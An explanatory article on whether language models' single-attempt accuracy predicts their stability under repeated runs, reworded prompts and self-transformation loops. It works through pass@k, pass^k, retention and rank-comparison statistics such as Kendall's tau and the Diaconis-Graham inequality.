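# Does single-attempt accuracy predict stability under repeated perturbation? Ranking shifts across language models

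## What single-attempt accuracy measures, and what it means to repeat or perturb a task

Researchers and developers usually compare language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks given to every model. They often give each model a single attempt at each task and rank the models by the percentage of tasks they solve.

Suppose one model solves 82% of a set of programming problems on a single attempt and another solves 78%. Other things being equal, someone who will give the model each problem once should choose the first. The choice is harder if a thousand customers will send the same request, if each will word it differently, or if the model's answer will become the input to its own next step. The choice then depends on stability, the extent to which correct results stay correct when someone repeats or changes the task. Whether the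 82% model is also more stable depends partly on how the models behave and partly on how stability is measured.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Single-attempt accuracy is also called pass@1. The "pass" refers to unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right output. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex, reported a more general measure, pass@k, taken from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test every candidate program and keep one that works.

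In customer service, a wrong refund does harm even if the next attempt would have been right. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a model acts as a service agent for a shop or an airline, therefore proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. When k = 1, pass^k equals single-attempt accuracy.

Three problems from the Codex paper show how much pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 can differ. A single program from one Codex model passed the tests with probability 0.9 on the first problem, 0.17 on the second and 0.005 on the third, so pass@1 averages about 36%. With five independent attempts per problem, pass@5 averages about 54%, mainly because the chance of at least one success on the second problem rises to 61%. Pass^5, which requires all five attempts to succeed, averages about 20%. Almost all of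 that comes from the first problem, which the model solves five times in a row with probability 0.59.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. They estimate pass@k as one minus the share of groups that contain only failures, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (models that carry out a task in several steps, often with software tools), gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 2.2%, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains only successes, while its estimated pass@8 is 100%.

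An agent with a true success rate of 80%, independent on each trial, would pass eight trials in a row with probability 0.8^8, or about 17%, well above the 2.2% estimate. The estimator is correct on average, but with ten trials of one task it can take only four values: 0% for seven or fewer successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. It becomes informative once evaluators average it over many tasks.

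Pass@1 is an average that evaluators have to estimate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that many papers report no other measure, and too often estimate it from a single run. On a benchmark of 100 problems, the gap between 82% and 78% is four problems, and a second run might change the result on some of them.

### Rerunning, rewording and feeding back

Papers use the words "reliability" and "robustness" for at least three different experiments.

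The simplest way to repeat a task is to run the same input again. A language model normally draws each word at random from a list of likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce different programs. Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, gave 16 models 100 recent LeetCode-style programming exercises and ran each exercise five times with the same prompt. They counted an exercise as reliably solved only if all five programs passed. τ-bench does not repeat the input exactly, because a second language model plays the customer and words the same request a little differently each time.

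In another kind of experiment, the evaluator changes the input once. This change, called a perturbation, should either leave the correct answer the same or alter it in a known way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, asked a coding model for a function that removes the lowercase letters from a string. The model wrote correct code when the function was named remove_lowercase, but when they changed only the name, to removeLowercase, it wrote code that converted the whole string to lowercase. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) applies the same method to entire software projects. It describes a generator that rewrites a project's source files without changing what the code does, so that the same tests can judge an agent's repair before and after the rewrite. If a perturbation changes the right course of action, the evaluator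 has to know how. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, sometimes delete a fact that the agent needs. The final answer stays the same, but the agent has to ask for the missing fact first.

The last experiment is the self-transformation loop, in which the model's output becomes its next input. In *EVALOOOP*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had models write code from a description, describe that code, write code from the new description, and so on. OpenAI's o3-mini began one loop with a correct function for checking that a list holds consecutive integers and no duplicates. By the fifth round, its description left out the condition about duplicates, and its code no longer checked for them.

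When someone reruns or rewords a task, a mistake in one attempt doesn't affect the next. In a loop, where each round works from the previous round's output, a mistake stays in the material and later rounds build on it. So there is no obvious reason to expect a model that does well in one experiment to do equally well in the others.

Other researchers use different terms for part of the same distinction. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, which studies models' attitudes to risk rather than their accuracy, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) borrow two terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability applies to running the same prompt again, and parallel-forms reliability applies to different versions of a prompt that should get the same response. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish consistency under identical conditions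 from robustness under changed ones. An experiment can confuse these two effects, because a reworded question may get a new answer only through random sampling. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned off random sampling so that they could attribute changed answers to the changed wording.

### Sustained score and retention

There are two natural ways to score the results, whether tasks are repeated or perturbed. A sustained score covers all tasks, so a task that the model failed at the first attempt counts as a failure. Retention is the share of tasks solved at the first attempt that the model still solves afterwards. The two scores can rank the same models in opposite order. In an invented example, each model tries ten tasks once and then tries a reworded version of each.

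| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Solved at the first attempt and again after rewording | 6 | 5 |
| Sustained score | 60% | 50% |
| Retention | 75% | 100% |

Model A leads on single-attempt accuracy and the sustained score but trails on retention. Both rankings are valid because users have different needs. Model A is the better choice for a user who wants as many tasks as possible done under both wordings. But someone who can check the first answer and then wants to rely on the model for the tasks it got right has reason to prefer B.

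Under this measure, the sustained score equals single-attempt accuracy multiplied by retention (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for model A). The models at 82% and 78% could plausibly switch ranks. If the first retains 90% of its successes, its sustained score is 73.8%, and the second overtakes it by retaining more than 94.6% of its own. Model B's sustained score cannot exceed 50%, so it could overtake model A only if A's retention fell below 62.5%.

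Published measures are close to these two scores but don't always match them. Faghih and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in every wording, which is a sustained score. They also report a flip rate, which covers only the questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. It is the share of those questions for which the model's most common answer across the wordings is wrong. One minus the flip rate is a lenient kind of retention, because a question still counts as retained after several wrong answers as long as the right answer is the most common.

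Other measures divide one total by another. Xu and colleagues subtract the score on perturbed tasks from the score on clean ones and divide the difference by the clean score, because a model with a low clean score has few points to lose and would otherwise look robust. Wang and colleagues had defined a similar relative drop in 2022, alongside a score over all tasks. A ratio of totals can differ from retention because new successes can offset lost ones. If model A lost two of its eight successes after rewording but solved the two tasks it had failed before, its total would stay at eight and the ratio would show no loss, but its retention would be 75%.

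Xu and colleagues' results include a case where the model with the higher accuracy on clean tasks was less stable. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of office work in banking, consulting and law, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 on clean tasks to 47.0 on perturbed ones, a relative loss of 46.6%. Kimi-K3 fell from 40.0 to 39.0, a loss of 2.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still scored higher on the perturbed tasks. The experiment used only 25 clean tasks from the benchmark, so the exact sizes of these drops should be treated with some caution.

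Some studies measure agreement instead of correctness. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, call a model robust on a question if it gives equivalent answers under every version of the prompt, whether or not those answers are right. Similarly, an agent that fails a task on every run gets a perfect score for that task on one of Rabanser and colleagues' measures. Measuring agreement is useful because predictable failures are easier to plan around, but *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) warns that weak models can combine high agreement with low accuracy.

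### Two views of the relation

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that accuracy is a good proxy for stability. In their view, a question that is easy for a model stays easy however it is worded, so a model becomes robust once it has mastered a task. They attribute robustness to competence at the particular task rather than to a general steadiness that differs between models, and conclude that separate efforts to measure robustness may deserve less emphasis. If they are right, a model well ahead on accuracy should seldom fall behind on stability, and most ranking changes should occur between models with nearly equal accuracy.

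Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give another reason to doubt reports that models are fragile. Many benchmarks score answers by matching exact wording or by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to fixed options. Rewording a prompt can lead the model to give the right answer in a form that this scoring misses, and the benchmark then records instability caused by the scoring.

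The opposing view treats stability as a separate property that evaluators have to measure directly. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where regulators do not accept a good average as proof of reliability. They describe their dimensions of reliability as "independent of raw capability" and hold that a more capable system is not automatically more reliable. They note that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. An operator could send the first agent's hard cases to a person, but could not do this with the second. Faghih and colleagues object to relying on total scores because a model's accuracy can stay almost the same after rewording even when many individual questions switch between right and wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*,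 also want accuracy and consistency assessed together, and propose G-Pass@k, a measure over repeated attempts that is meant to capture both.

The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rabanser and colleagues use "independent" to mean that a system could in principle have one property without the other, which is compatible with the two rising together in most actual models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare results across datasets that range from very easy to very hard. A strong relation across those datasets shows that models are steadier on easy material, but not which of two models is steadier on the same material, and someone choosing between 82% and 78% needs to know the latter. Their study also acknowledges that it did not test closed-source models, tool use or deliberately hostile changes to the prompt. The choice of score also affects the result, because accuracy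 is a factor in a sustained score, whereas retention divides it out.

Several kinds of evidence can narrow the remaining dispute. Probability theory shows how closely accuracy and stability would correlate under simple assumptions about how models fail. Comparisons of two rankings of the same models measure how much the order changes, either by the average number of places that models move (mean absolute rank deviation) or by the share of pairs that swap (the pairwise reversal rate). Self-transformation loops and other chained tasks show what happens when errors can build up, whereas rewording or rerunning a task starts each attempt afresh. Agent tests on successive model releases can show whether stability has risen along with accuracy.

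## What probability theory predicts about accuracy and stability

Part of the relation between accuracy and stability follows from simple arithmetic. The relation depends on whether a model's failures recur on the same tasks or are spread across all tasks in repeated runs, and on how many correct answers are lost in each round of a self-transformation loop.

### Repeated runs

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. The probability that k attempts all succeed is then p^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses the same definition for a single task. Pass@1 is the mean of p over all tasks, and pass^k is the mean of p^k.

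These two means can rank models differently. In another invented example, model A solves each task with probability 0.8, while model B always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A leads on pass@1 by 80% to 70%. But A solves a task twice in a row only 64% of the time, while B stays at 70% because it always solves the same tasks. When all five attempts must succeed, B leads by 70% to 33%.

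For two attempts, pass^2 exactly equals pass@1 squared plus the variance of p across tasks. That gives 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 for A and 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70 for B. The ranking therefore depends on both pass@1 and the variance, and a benchmark that reports only pass@1 omits the variance.

With more attempts, a pass@1 of m only tells us that pass^k lies between m^k and m. It equals m^k when all tasks are equally hard for the model (as for A), and m when the model solves each task always or never (as for B). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a hypothetical financial company that ships a refund agent with a pass@1 of 72% and also tracks pass^5. The agent's pass^5 could be anything from 19% to 72%. By the same reasoning, a model with a pass@1 of 82% is certain to stay ahead over five attempts only if its rival's pass@1 is below 37%. If the rival's pass@1 is 78%, the model could fall behind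 over just two attempts.

A more useful condition looks at the whole spread of p. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, plot for each threshold τ the share of tasks that a model solves with probability at least τ. If G(τ) is that share, the area under the curve is pass@1. They prove that a model whose curve is nowhere below its rival's also does at least as well on pass@k for every k. Their proof carries over to pass^k, which is a weighted area under the same curve:

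pass^k = ∫ k τ^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1.

If one model's curve is never below another's, its pass^k cannot be lower, because the weights are never negative. As k grows, the weight moves towards τ = 1, so if two curves cross, the models' ranking can change with k. For large k, the model that solves more tasks almost without fail ranks higher.

Curves do cross in practice. Dragoi and colleagues compared versions of one small Qwen model trained with different reinforcement learning methods. On a set of integration problems, the GRPO version had a higher pass@1 than the KL-Cov version (59.7% against 58.6%), but it solved fewer of the problems with a success rate of at least 0.8 (48.7% against 56.3%). On *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash came last of 11 models on a single attempt, with 28%, but tied for third when all eight runs had to pass, with 18%.

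The curves cannot cross if a single ability explains all the results. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe this assumption as one of several theories of what a test score measures. In its simplest form, known from educational testing as item response theory, each model has one ability, each question has one difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the two. The abler model then has the higher p on every question, so it leads on pass@1 and on pass^k for every k. This is a strict version of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that stability comes with competence. It can be tested, because one ability is not enough to describe two models that swap places by more than sampling error can explain. Jo and Wilson doubt that statistical models for human test-takers fit AI systems without changes, because wording, context and sampling settings shift an AI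 system's results systematically, whereas errors in those statistical models are random noise.

These predictions assume independent attempts. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, notes that pass^k is the probability of k successes in k new attempts only if the attempts are independent and follow the same distribution, given the task and a fixed configuration. If a provider updates a model during the runs, or a server fault spoils a whole batch, the formula no longer applies.

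### Why the gap is widest for middling models

If a model solves a task with probability p, the gap between its chance of succeeding once and its chance of succeeding five times in a row is p − p^5. The gap is zero if the model always or never solves the task, and reaches its maximum of about 53 percentage points when p is about 0.67. A model with a pass@1 near 0% or 100% must have a success probability near that same value on most tasks, so its overall gap is small. A model with a middling pass@1 can have intermediate probabilities on many tasks, so its overall gap can be larger.

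Zhou and colleagues, who ran each programming exercise five times, explain the pattern by the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which is greatest at p = 0.5. This explanation is exact for two runs, because the drop from single-attempt accuracy to success on both runs, p − p^2, equals that variance. With more runs the peak rises, to 0.67 for five and 0.74 for eight, so the models most at risk are those with single-attempt accuracy somewhat above 0.5.

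A model with a middling average can still have a small gap between its single-run pass rate and the share of exercises it solves in all five runs, as model B shows. In Zhou and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the widest gap. It passed 53.8% of single runs but solved only 36.0% of the exercises in all five. If every exercise had been equally hard for it, it would have solved under 5% of them in all five. So even this model was much more like B than A, and it failed largely on the same exercises each time.

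### Loops

In a loop, let a be the first-attempt accuracy and r the retention per round, meaning the share of still-correct answers that survive one more transformation. If r stays constant and wrong answers never become right again, the sustained score after n transformations is

a × r^n.

Suppose the 82% model from the previous section retains 97% of its correct answers in each round, and the 78% model retains 99%.

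| Transformations | 82% model, 97% retention | 78% model, 99% retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 79.5% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 77.2% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 75.7% |
| 9 | 62.3% | 71.3% |

The order flips at the third transformation, and after nine the 78% model leads by nine points, because its advantage in retention compounds while the other model's advantage in accuracy counts only once. The scores cross after ln(a₁/a₂) / ln(r₂/r₁) transformations, which is 2.45 here, where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the 82% and the 78% model. The result is very sensitive to retention. If the 82% model retained 98.5% instead of 97%, it would keep its lead until the tenth transformation. An evaluator who knows retention only to within a point or two cannot predict when, or whether, the order will change.

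In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this is called a constant hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to tasks of different lengths, using data from the research organisation METR and measuring length in the minutes a human would need rather than in rounds. In this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. If 97% of correct answers survive each round, their half-life is about 23 rounds, and if 99% survive, it is about 69.

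### What breaks the constant-retention model

Survivor selection can make retention rise from round to round even though no task becomes safer. Suppose a model starts a loop with 100 correct programs. Half are robust and never break, and half are fragile and survive each round with probability 0.8. Retention is 90% in the first round and almost 98% by the tenth, because most of the fragile programs have already broken. Extrapolating from the first round would give 39 correct programs after nine rounds, but about 57 are left.

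Survivor selection can also produce a false prediction that two models will swap ranks. Suppose two models attempt 100 tasks and both solve the same 78, each retaining 99% of them per round. One model also solves four harder tasks, of which it retains only 60% per round. After one round, retention is 97% for the model that solved 82 tasks and 99% for the other, the same figures as in the table. The formula again predicts a reversal at the third transformation, but the more accurate model never falls behind, and both models solve about 71% of the tasks after nine rounds. The more accurate model's retention was lower only because it had solved harder tasks. A fair comparison of retention therefore has to use the tasks that both models solved at the first attempt.

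Ord raised the same problem in a footnote, noting that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the average over all tasks will look like a falling failure rate. In 2026 he concluded that agents' failure rates do decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind this conclusion cannot support it. A curve of success against task length that appears to show a falling failure rate could come from a mix of tasks whose individual rates are constant or even rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant failure rate, but a standard fit to the pooled results indicated a steep decline.

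Repeated runs can test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, a model is as likely to pass a task twice as to pass one task of twice the length. Pass^2 at one length should then equal pass@1 at double that length, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both. Survivor selection affects both measures equally, so it cannot cause a difference between them. If pass^2 is higher, the failure rate rises as the task goes on. Zhao adds that this inference holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as they would be in a short one, and reports experiments with two open models in which they were not.

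Accumulating errors lower retention over time, even on tasks that were once safe. A description may still lead to a correct program after losing one detail but not after losing three. Survivor selection has the opposite effect, so the two can partly cancel out and make retention look constant. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline across 36 combinations of model and task. A constant rate of loss fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, accuracy followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length. The constant-retention formula is therefore a reasonable first approximation for total scores, though a good fit doesn't establish that any single task follows it.

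A loop may also test a skill that the first attempt did not. In EvaLooop, the language model has to describe its code as well as write it, and one bad description is enough to lose the task. Jo and Wilson describe a model from educational testing in which a question requires several skills and strength in one cannot make up for lack of another. Under that model, retention in a loop is roughly the chance of a faithful description multiplied by the chance of correct code from that description. A language model with 98% on descriptions and 99% on code retains about 97%, while one with 99.5% on both retains 99%. Pass@1 on a coding benchmark directly measures only the writing of code from the original description, so how well it predicts the result of the loop depends on how strongly the two skills correlate across language models.

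### When every model is near 100%

When two models are far apart in accuracy, the weaker can overtake only if the stronger loses a large share of its successes. But when their accuracies are close, a small difference in retention can reverse the order. After a single transformation, a model with 99% accuracy that keeps 96% of its successes falls just below a model with 98% accuracy that keeps 97%.

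When all models score close to 100%, they hardly differ in accuracy (the ceiling effect), so almost all the differences in their sustained scores come from retention. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 98% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the distance to 99%, so the original order may itself be due to sampling error. A weak correlation between accuracy and stability on such a benchmark may therefore be due more to the easy tasks than to the models.

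A wide spread of accuracies makes a ranking harder to change. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on reworded questions and found that their order hardly changed. Their average accuracies ranged from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%. With differences that large, rewording would have had to cause very large drops in accuracy to reorder most pairs of models.

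For plain reruns, a high score limits how unstable a model can be. If pass@1 is 98%, pass^5 must be at least 0.98^5, or about 90%. There is no such floor for rewording or loops, because they give the model inputs that the pass@1 measurement did not cover.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers in image classification studied a related question several years earlier. Their models sort photographs into categories such as "dog" or "truck". Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images for two standard benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. Plotted against accuracy on the old images, accuracy on the new ones lay close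 to a straight line:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than one, so the more accurate models lost less accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, keeping 97% of its score, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, keeping 85%. Here, accuracy on the original test predicted both the score on the new test and the share of the original score that a model kept. That share is a ratio of overall scores, not retention in the strict sense, because the new test used different images.

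If accuracy on the new test follows from accuracy on the old one, a high score on the new test does not show that a model is especially robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines effective robustness as how far a model's accuracy on the changed test is above or below the accuracy that the line predicts. The paper gives the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model still scores higher, but its effective robustness is negative because the ImageNet formula above predicts about 80% for it. The formula predicts only about 69% for the first model, so that model's effective robustness is positive.

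Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models and found that few had much effective robustness. Most techniques meant to improve it made no difference on naturally occurring changes, with the main exception being training on larger and more varied data. They also warn against using effective robustness alone. On neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberately misleading images averaged 6.7 points above the line, but where a direct comparison was possible, this training had lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. Retention should not be used alone either.

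In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to more than 3,000 trained models and to satellite and wildlife photographs. Before fitting the lines, they stretched the accuracy scale near its ends, because a model at 98% has little room to improve. On their scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about as long as the step from 50% to 60%, which partly corrects for the ceiling effect. Most of the lines fitted almost perfectly, but some changes in the data broke the pattern. Among models trained to find tumours in tissue samples, those with 95% accuracy on familiar samples scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% when tested on samples from a new hospital.

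Accuracy on one test predicts accuracy on others less regularly for language models. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other sets of questions. Accuracy on SQuAD predicted accuracy elsewhere only among models that had learned the task in a similar way. Models that answered without training on SQuAD, or after seeing only a few examples in the prompt, did much better on the other questions than trained models with the same SQuAD accuracy. The best trained model beat the best prompted model by more than ten points on SQuAD, yet the two did about equally well on the other questions, so ranking both kinds together by SQuAD score would have given a misleading comparison of their accuracy elsewhere. *The Effect of Natural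 Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) had already found that more training data did not reliably help, since many models trained on several sets of questions were little or no more robust than those trained on SQuAD alone.

Distance from the line may not be a lasting property of a model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them on seven other sets of sentences at many points during training. They then removed the part of each result that accuracy on the original task could explain. If the remainder reflected general robustness, a model that did better than expected on one set should have done so on the others too. They found no consistent pattern. The remainders for two sets could rise and fall together for one model and move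 in opposite directions for another. They compared stages of training within each model, on a single kind of task, so the results do not rule out lasting differences between finished models. But the results give a reason not to assume that a model that withstands one kind of change will withstand another.

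## What rank deviation and reversal rates can and cannot show

Most studies of accuracy and stability rank the same models twice, once by each score. Mean absolute rank deviation and the pairwise reversal rate both measure how much the two rankings differ. But either can be large or small for reasons that have little to do with stability, such as the number of models, the gaps between their scores, and the number of tasks.

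### Both measures for five models

For n models, let aᵢ be model i's place in the accuracy ranking and sᵢ its place in the stability ranking. Then:

mean absolute rank deviation = (|a₁ − s₁| + … + |aₙ − sₙ|) / n

pairwise reversal rate = (number of pairs whose order differs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Five models form ten pairs. The table shows two ways in which an invented stability ranking could differ from the accuracy ranking.

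| | Place by accuracy | Two neighbouring pairs swap | First and third swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model W | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model X | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Model Y | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Model Z | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean absolute rank deviation | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise reversal rate | | 20% | 30% |
| Kendall's tau | | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Swapping V with W and X with Y moves the five models four places in total, an average of 0.8, and so does swapping V with X. The first change reverses two of the ten pairs, V–W and X–Y. The second reverses V–X, V–W and W–X, because W stays in second place while V drops below it and X rises above it.

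### Footrule, tau and the Diaconis-Graham inequality

Both measures are versions of much older statistics. *Tables of the Distribution of Spearman's Footrule* (Ury and Kleinecke, 1979) defines the footrule as the sum of the absolute differences between the ranks. This is the total number of places moved, and dividing it by n gives the mean absolute rank deviation. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is one minus twice the reversal rate, so it runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones.

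Some papers rescale tau, which can confuse readers. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) compares the rankings of 11 models before and after shuffling the answer options on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It reports a tau of 0.564, defined as rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which would mean that 44% of pairs changed order. But the accuracies it lists show 12 reversals among 55 pairs, or 22%, which gives an unrescaled tau of 0.564. Models moved 1.6 places on average.

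Spearman's rank correlation uses squared rank differences:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

Squaring gives large rank changes much more weight than small ones, so the correlation can be high even when many models move a short distance. Fang and colleagues repeated their loop experiment on 13 models with different prompts and sampling temperatures (which control how randomly a model chooses words), and report correlations above 0.95 with the original ranking. If the first of 13 models swapped with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, 12 of the 13 would change places, yet the correlation would still be 0.967 and Kendall's tau would be 0.846. A correlation above 0.95 therefore rules out large changes in the ranking, but many neighbouring models could still have swapped places.

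The footrule also limits how high the correlation can be. The sum of squared rank differences is at least the footrule squared, divided by the number of models, and *The exact Spearman rho-footrule region via optimal transport* (2026) sharpens this bound. Even the simple version shows that if 96 models move 6.9 places on average, the correlation cannot exceed 0.97. The correlation can still be close to 0.97, although a move of seven places would matter to most people choosing a model.

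In 1977 Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved an inequality that connects the footrule with the number of reversed pairs. If D is the footrule and I is the number of reversed pairs, then I ≤ D ≤ 2I. Archer, Geary and Laudone (2024), in *Pattern-avoiding shallow permutations*, give the fuller form:

I + T ≤ D ≤ 2I

Here T is the smallest number of swaps that turns one ranking into the other, where each swap can exchange any two models. The footrule D reaches its upper limit, 2I, when no three models appear in exactly opposite order in the two rankings. This holds for the neighbour swaps in the table, where D = 4 and I = 2. When V and X swap, the order V, W, X becomes X, W, V, so D is less than 2I. With I = 3 and T = 1, D equals its lower limit, 4.

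In terms of the mean deviation d and the reversal rate R, the simple form becomes:

d / (n − 1) ≤ R ≤ 2d / (n − 1)

A reader can use this inequality to estimate one measure when a paper reports only the other. In Fang and colleagues' EvaLooop results, where 96 models move by an average of 6.9 places, the reversal rate must lie between 7.3% and 14.5%, and it is actually about one pair in ten. A reader can also use the inequality to catch errors, since at least one figure is wrong if the two fall outside these limits. Because each measure determines the other to within a factor of two, reporting both adds only a little information, mainly about whether whole groups of models reversed their order.

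When ranking changes are large, the same average rank deviation can occur with different reversal rates. Suppose the top three of six models swap places with the bottom three, but each group keeps its internal order. Every model moves three places, and nine of the 15 pairs (60%) change order. If the whole ranking is reversed instead, the average move is still three places, but the reversal rate is 100%.

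### What a random order would give

Rank deviation and reversal rates mean little without a baseline. One baseline is to rank the models' stability at random, as if accuracy carried no information about it. Each pair of models would then be equally likely to keep or reverse its order, so the expected reversal rate is 50% regardless of how many models are ranked.

The expected mean deviation grows with the list. Daly and Vojtěchovský (2015), in *How permutations displace points and stretch intervals*, prove that it is

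(n² − 1) / (3n)

Averaging a model's distance to every place where it could land gives its expected shift. With five models, the first-ranked model moves 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 places with equal probability, an average of 2. The averages for the others are 1.4, 1.2, 1.4 and 2. The mean of all five is 1.6, which matches the formula.

| Models | Mean deviation in random order | Largest possible mean deviation |
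|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| 96 | 32.0 | 48.0 |

Mean deviations from lists of different lengths are therefore not comparable. An average move of 0.8 places is half of what a random order would give for five models, but only 2.5% of what it would give for 96. Dividing each mean deviation by its random expectation makes them roughly comparable. By this measure, the shuffled MMLU questions changed the ranking more, because their average move of 1.6 places is 45% of the random figure, while 6.9 places among 96 models is 22%.

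Some authors divide the footrule by its largest possible value instead, and then a random order does not score 0.5 on average. *A Weighted Generalization of the Graham-Diaconis Inequality for Ranked List Similarity* (2018) computed both measures for every possible order of ten items, and the averages were 0.50 for the reversal rate and 0.66 for the rescaled footrule. A rescaled footrule of 0.5 is therefore better than chance, unlike a reversal rate of 0.5.

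With few models, chance alone can produce a good match between two rankings. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 14 have at most two reversed pairs, so a random order would give a reversal rate of 20% or less about 12% of the time. Ury and Kleinecke provide exact tables of the footrule for up to ten items and approximate results for 11 to 15, and consider a normal approximation adequate for longer lists. The doctoral thesis *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs* gives the footrule's variance, which it credits to Diaconis and Graham. For 96 randomly ordered models, this variance implies that the mean deviation has a standard deviation of only about 2.1 places. A mean deviation of 6.9 places is therefore 12 standard deviations below the value expected from random ordering. But this only rules out a complete lack of relationship between accuracy and stability, which few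 people would defend for a sustained score.

### What the measures leave out

A reversal rate doesn't measure how far apart two models' scores are. Suppose one model leads another by four points on accuracy but trails it on stability. The pair counts as one reversal whether their stability scores are 70.0 and 70.1 or 40 and 70. Choosing the more accurate model means losing 0.1 points of stability in the first case and 30 in the second. A study can report this loss by subtracting the most accurate model's stability score from the most stable model's.

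Both measures also leave out the direction of each move. They can give the same result whether a small model climbs ten places or falls ten. Averaging signed moves across all the models would not help, because rises and falls always cancel out. Readers need the list of individual changes to see whether a particular developer's models or a particular type of model tend to fall.

The previous section showed that a small change in scores can reorder models whose scores are close but not models whose scores are far apart. Rank deviation and reversal rates therefore depend partly on how close the scores are, so it is hard to compare results from an easy benchmark, where scores are close together, with results from one that spreads the models out.

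**Weak models.** Conversely, including much weaker models can make a ranking look more stable. Suppose five such models join the five whose first and third swapped, and the weaker models keep their order and never overtake a stronger one. The three reversals are now among 45 pairs, so the reversal rate falls from 30% to 6.7%. The mean deviation halves to 0.4 places, but nothing has changed for someone choosing among the five strong models. A study with models of very different sizes should therefore also report both measures for the models that a user might realistically choose between.

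Rank deviation and reversal rates count a swap between first and second place as much as one between 95th and 96th. In *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, Kumar and Vassilvitskii objected to this equal weighting for search engines, where users care much more about the first results than the last. They extended both the footrule and Kendall's tau with weights for position and for the importance of each item, and showed that a version of the Diaconis-Graham inequality still holds.

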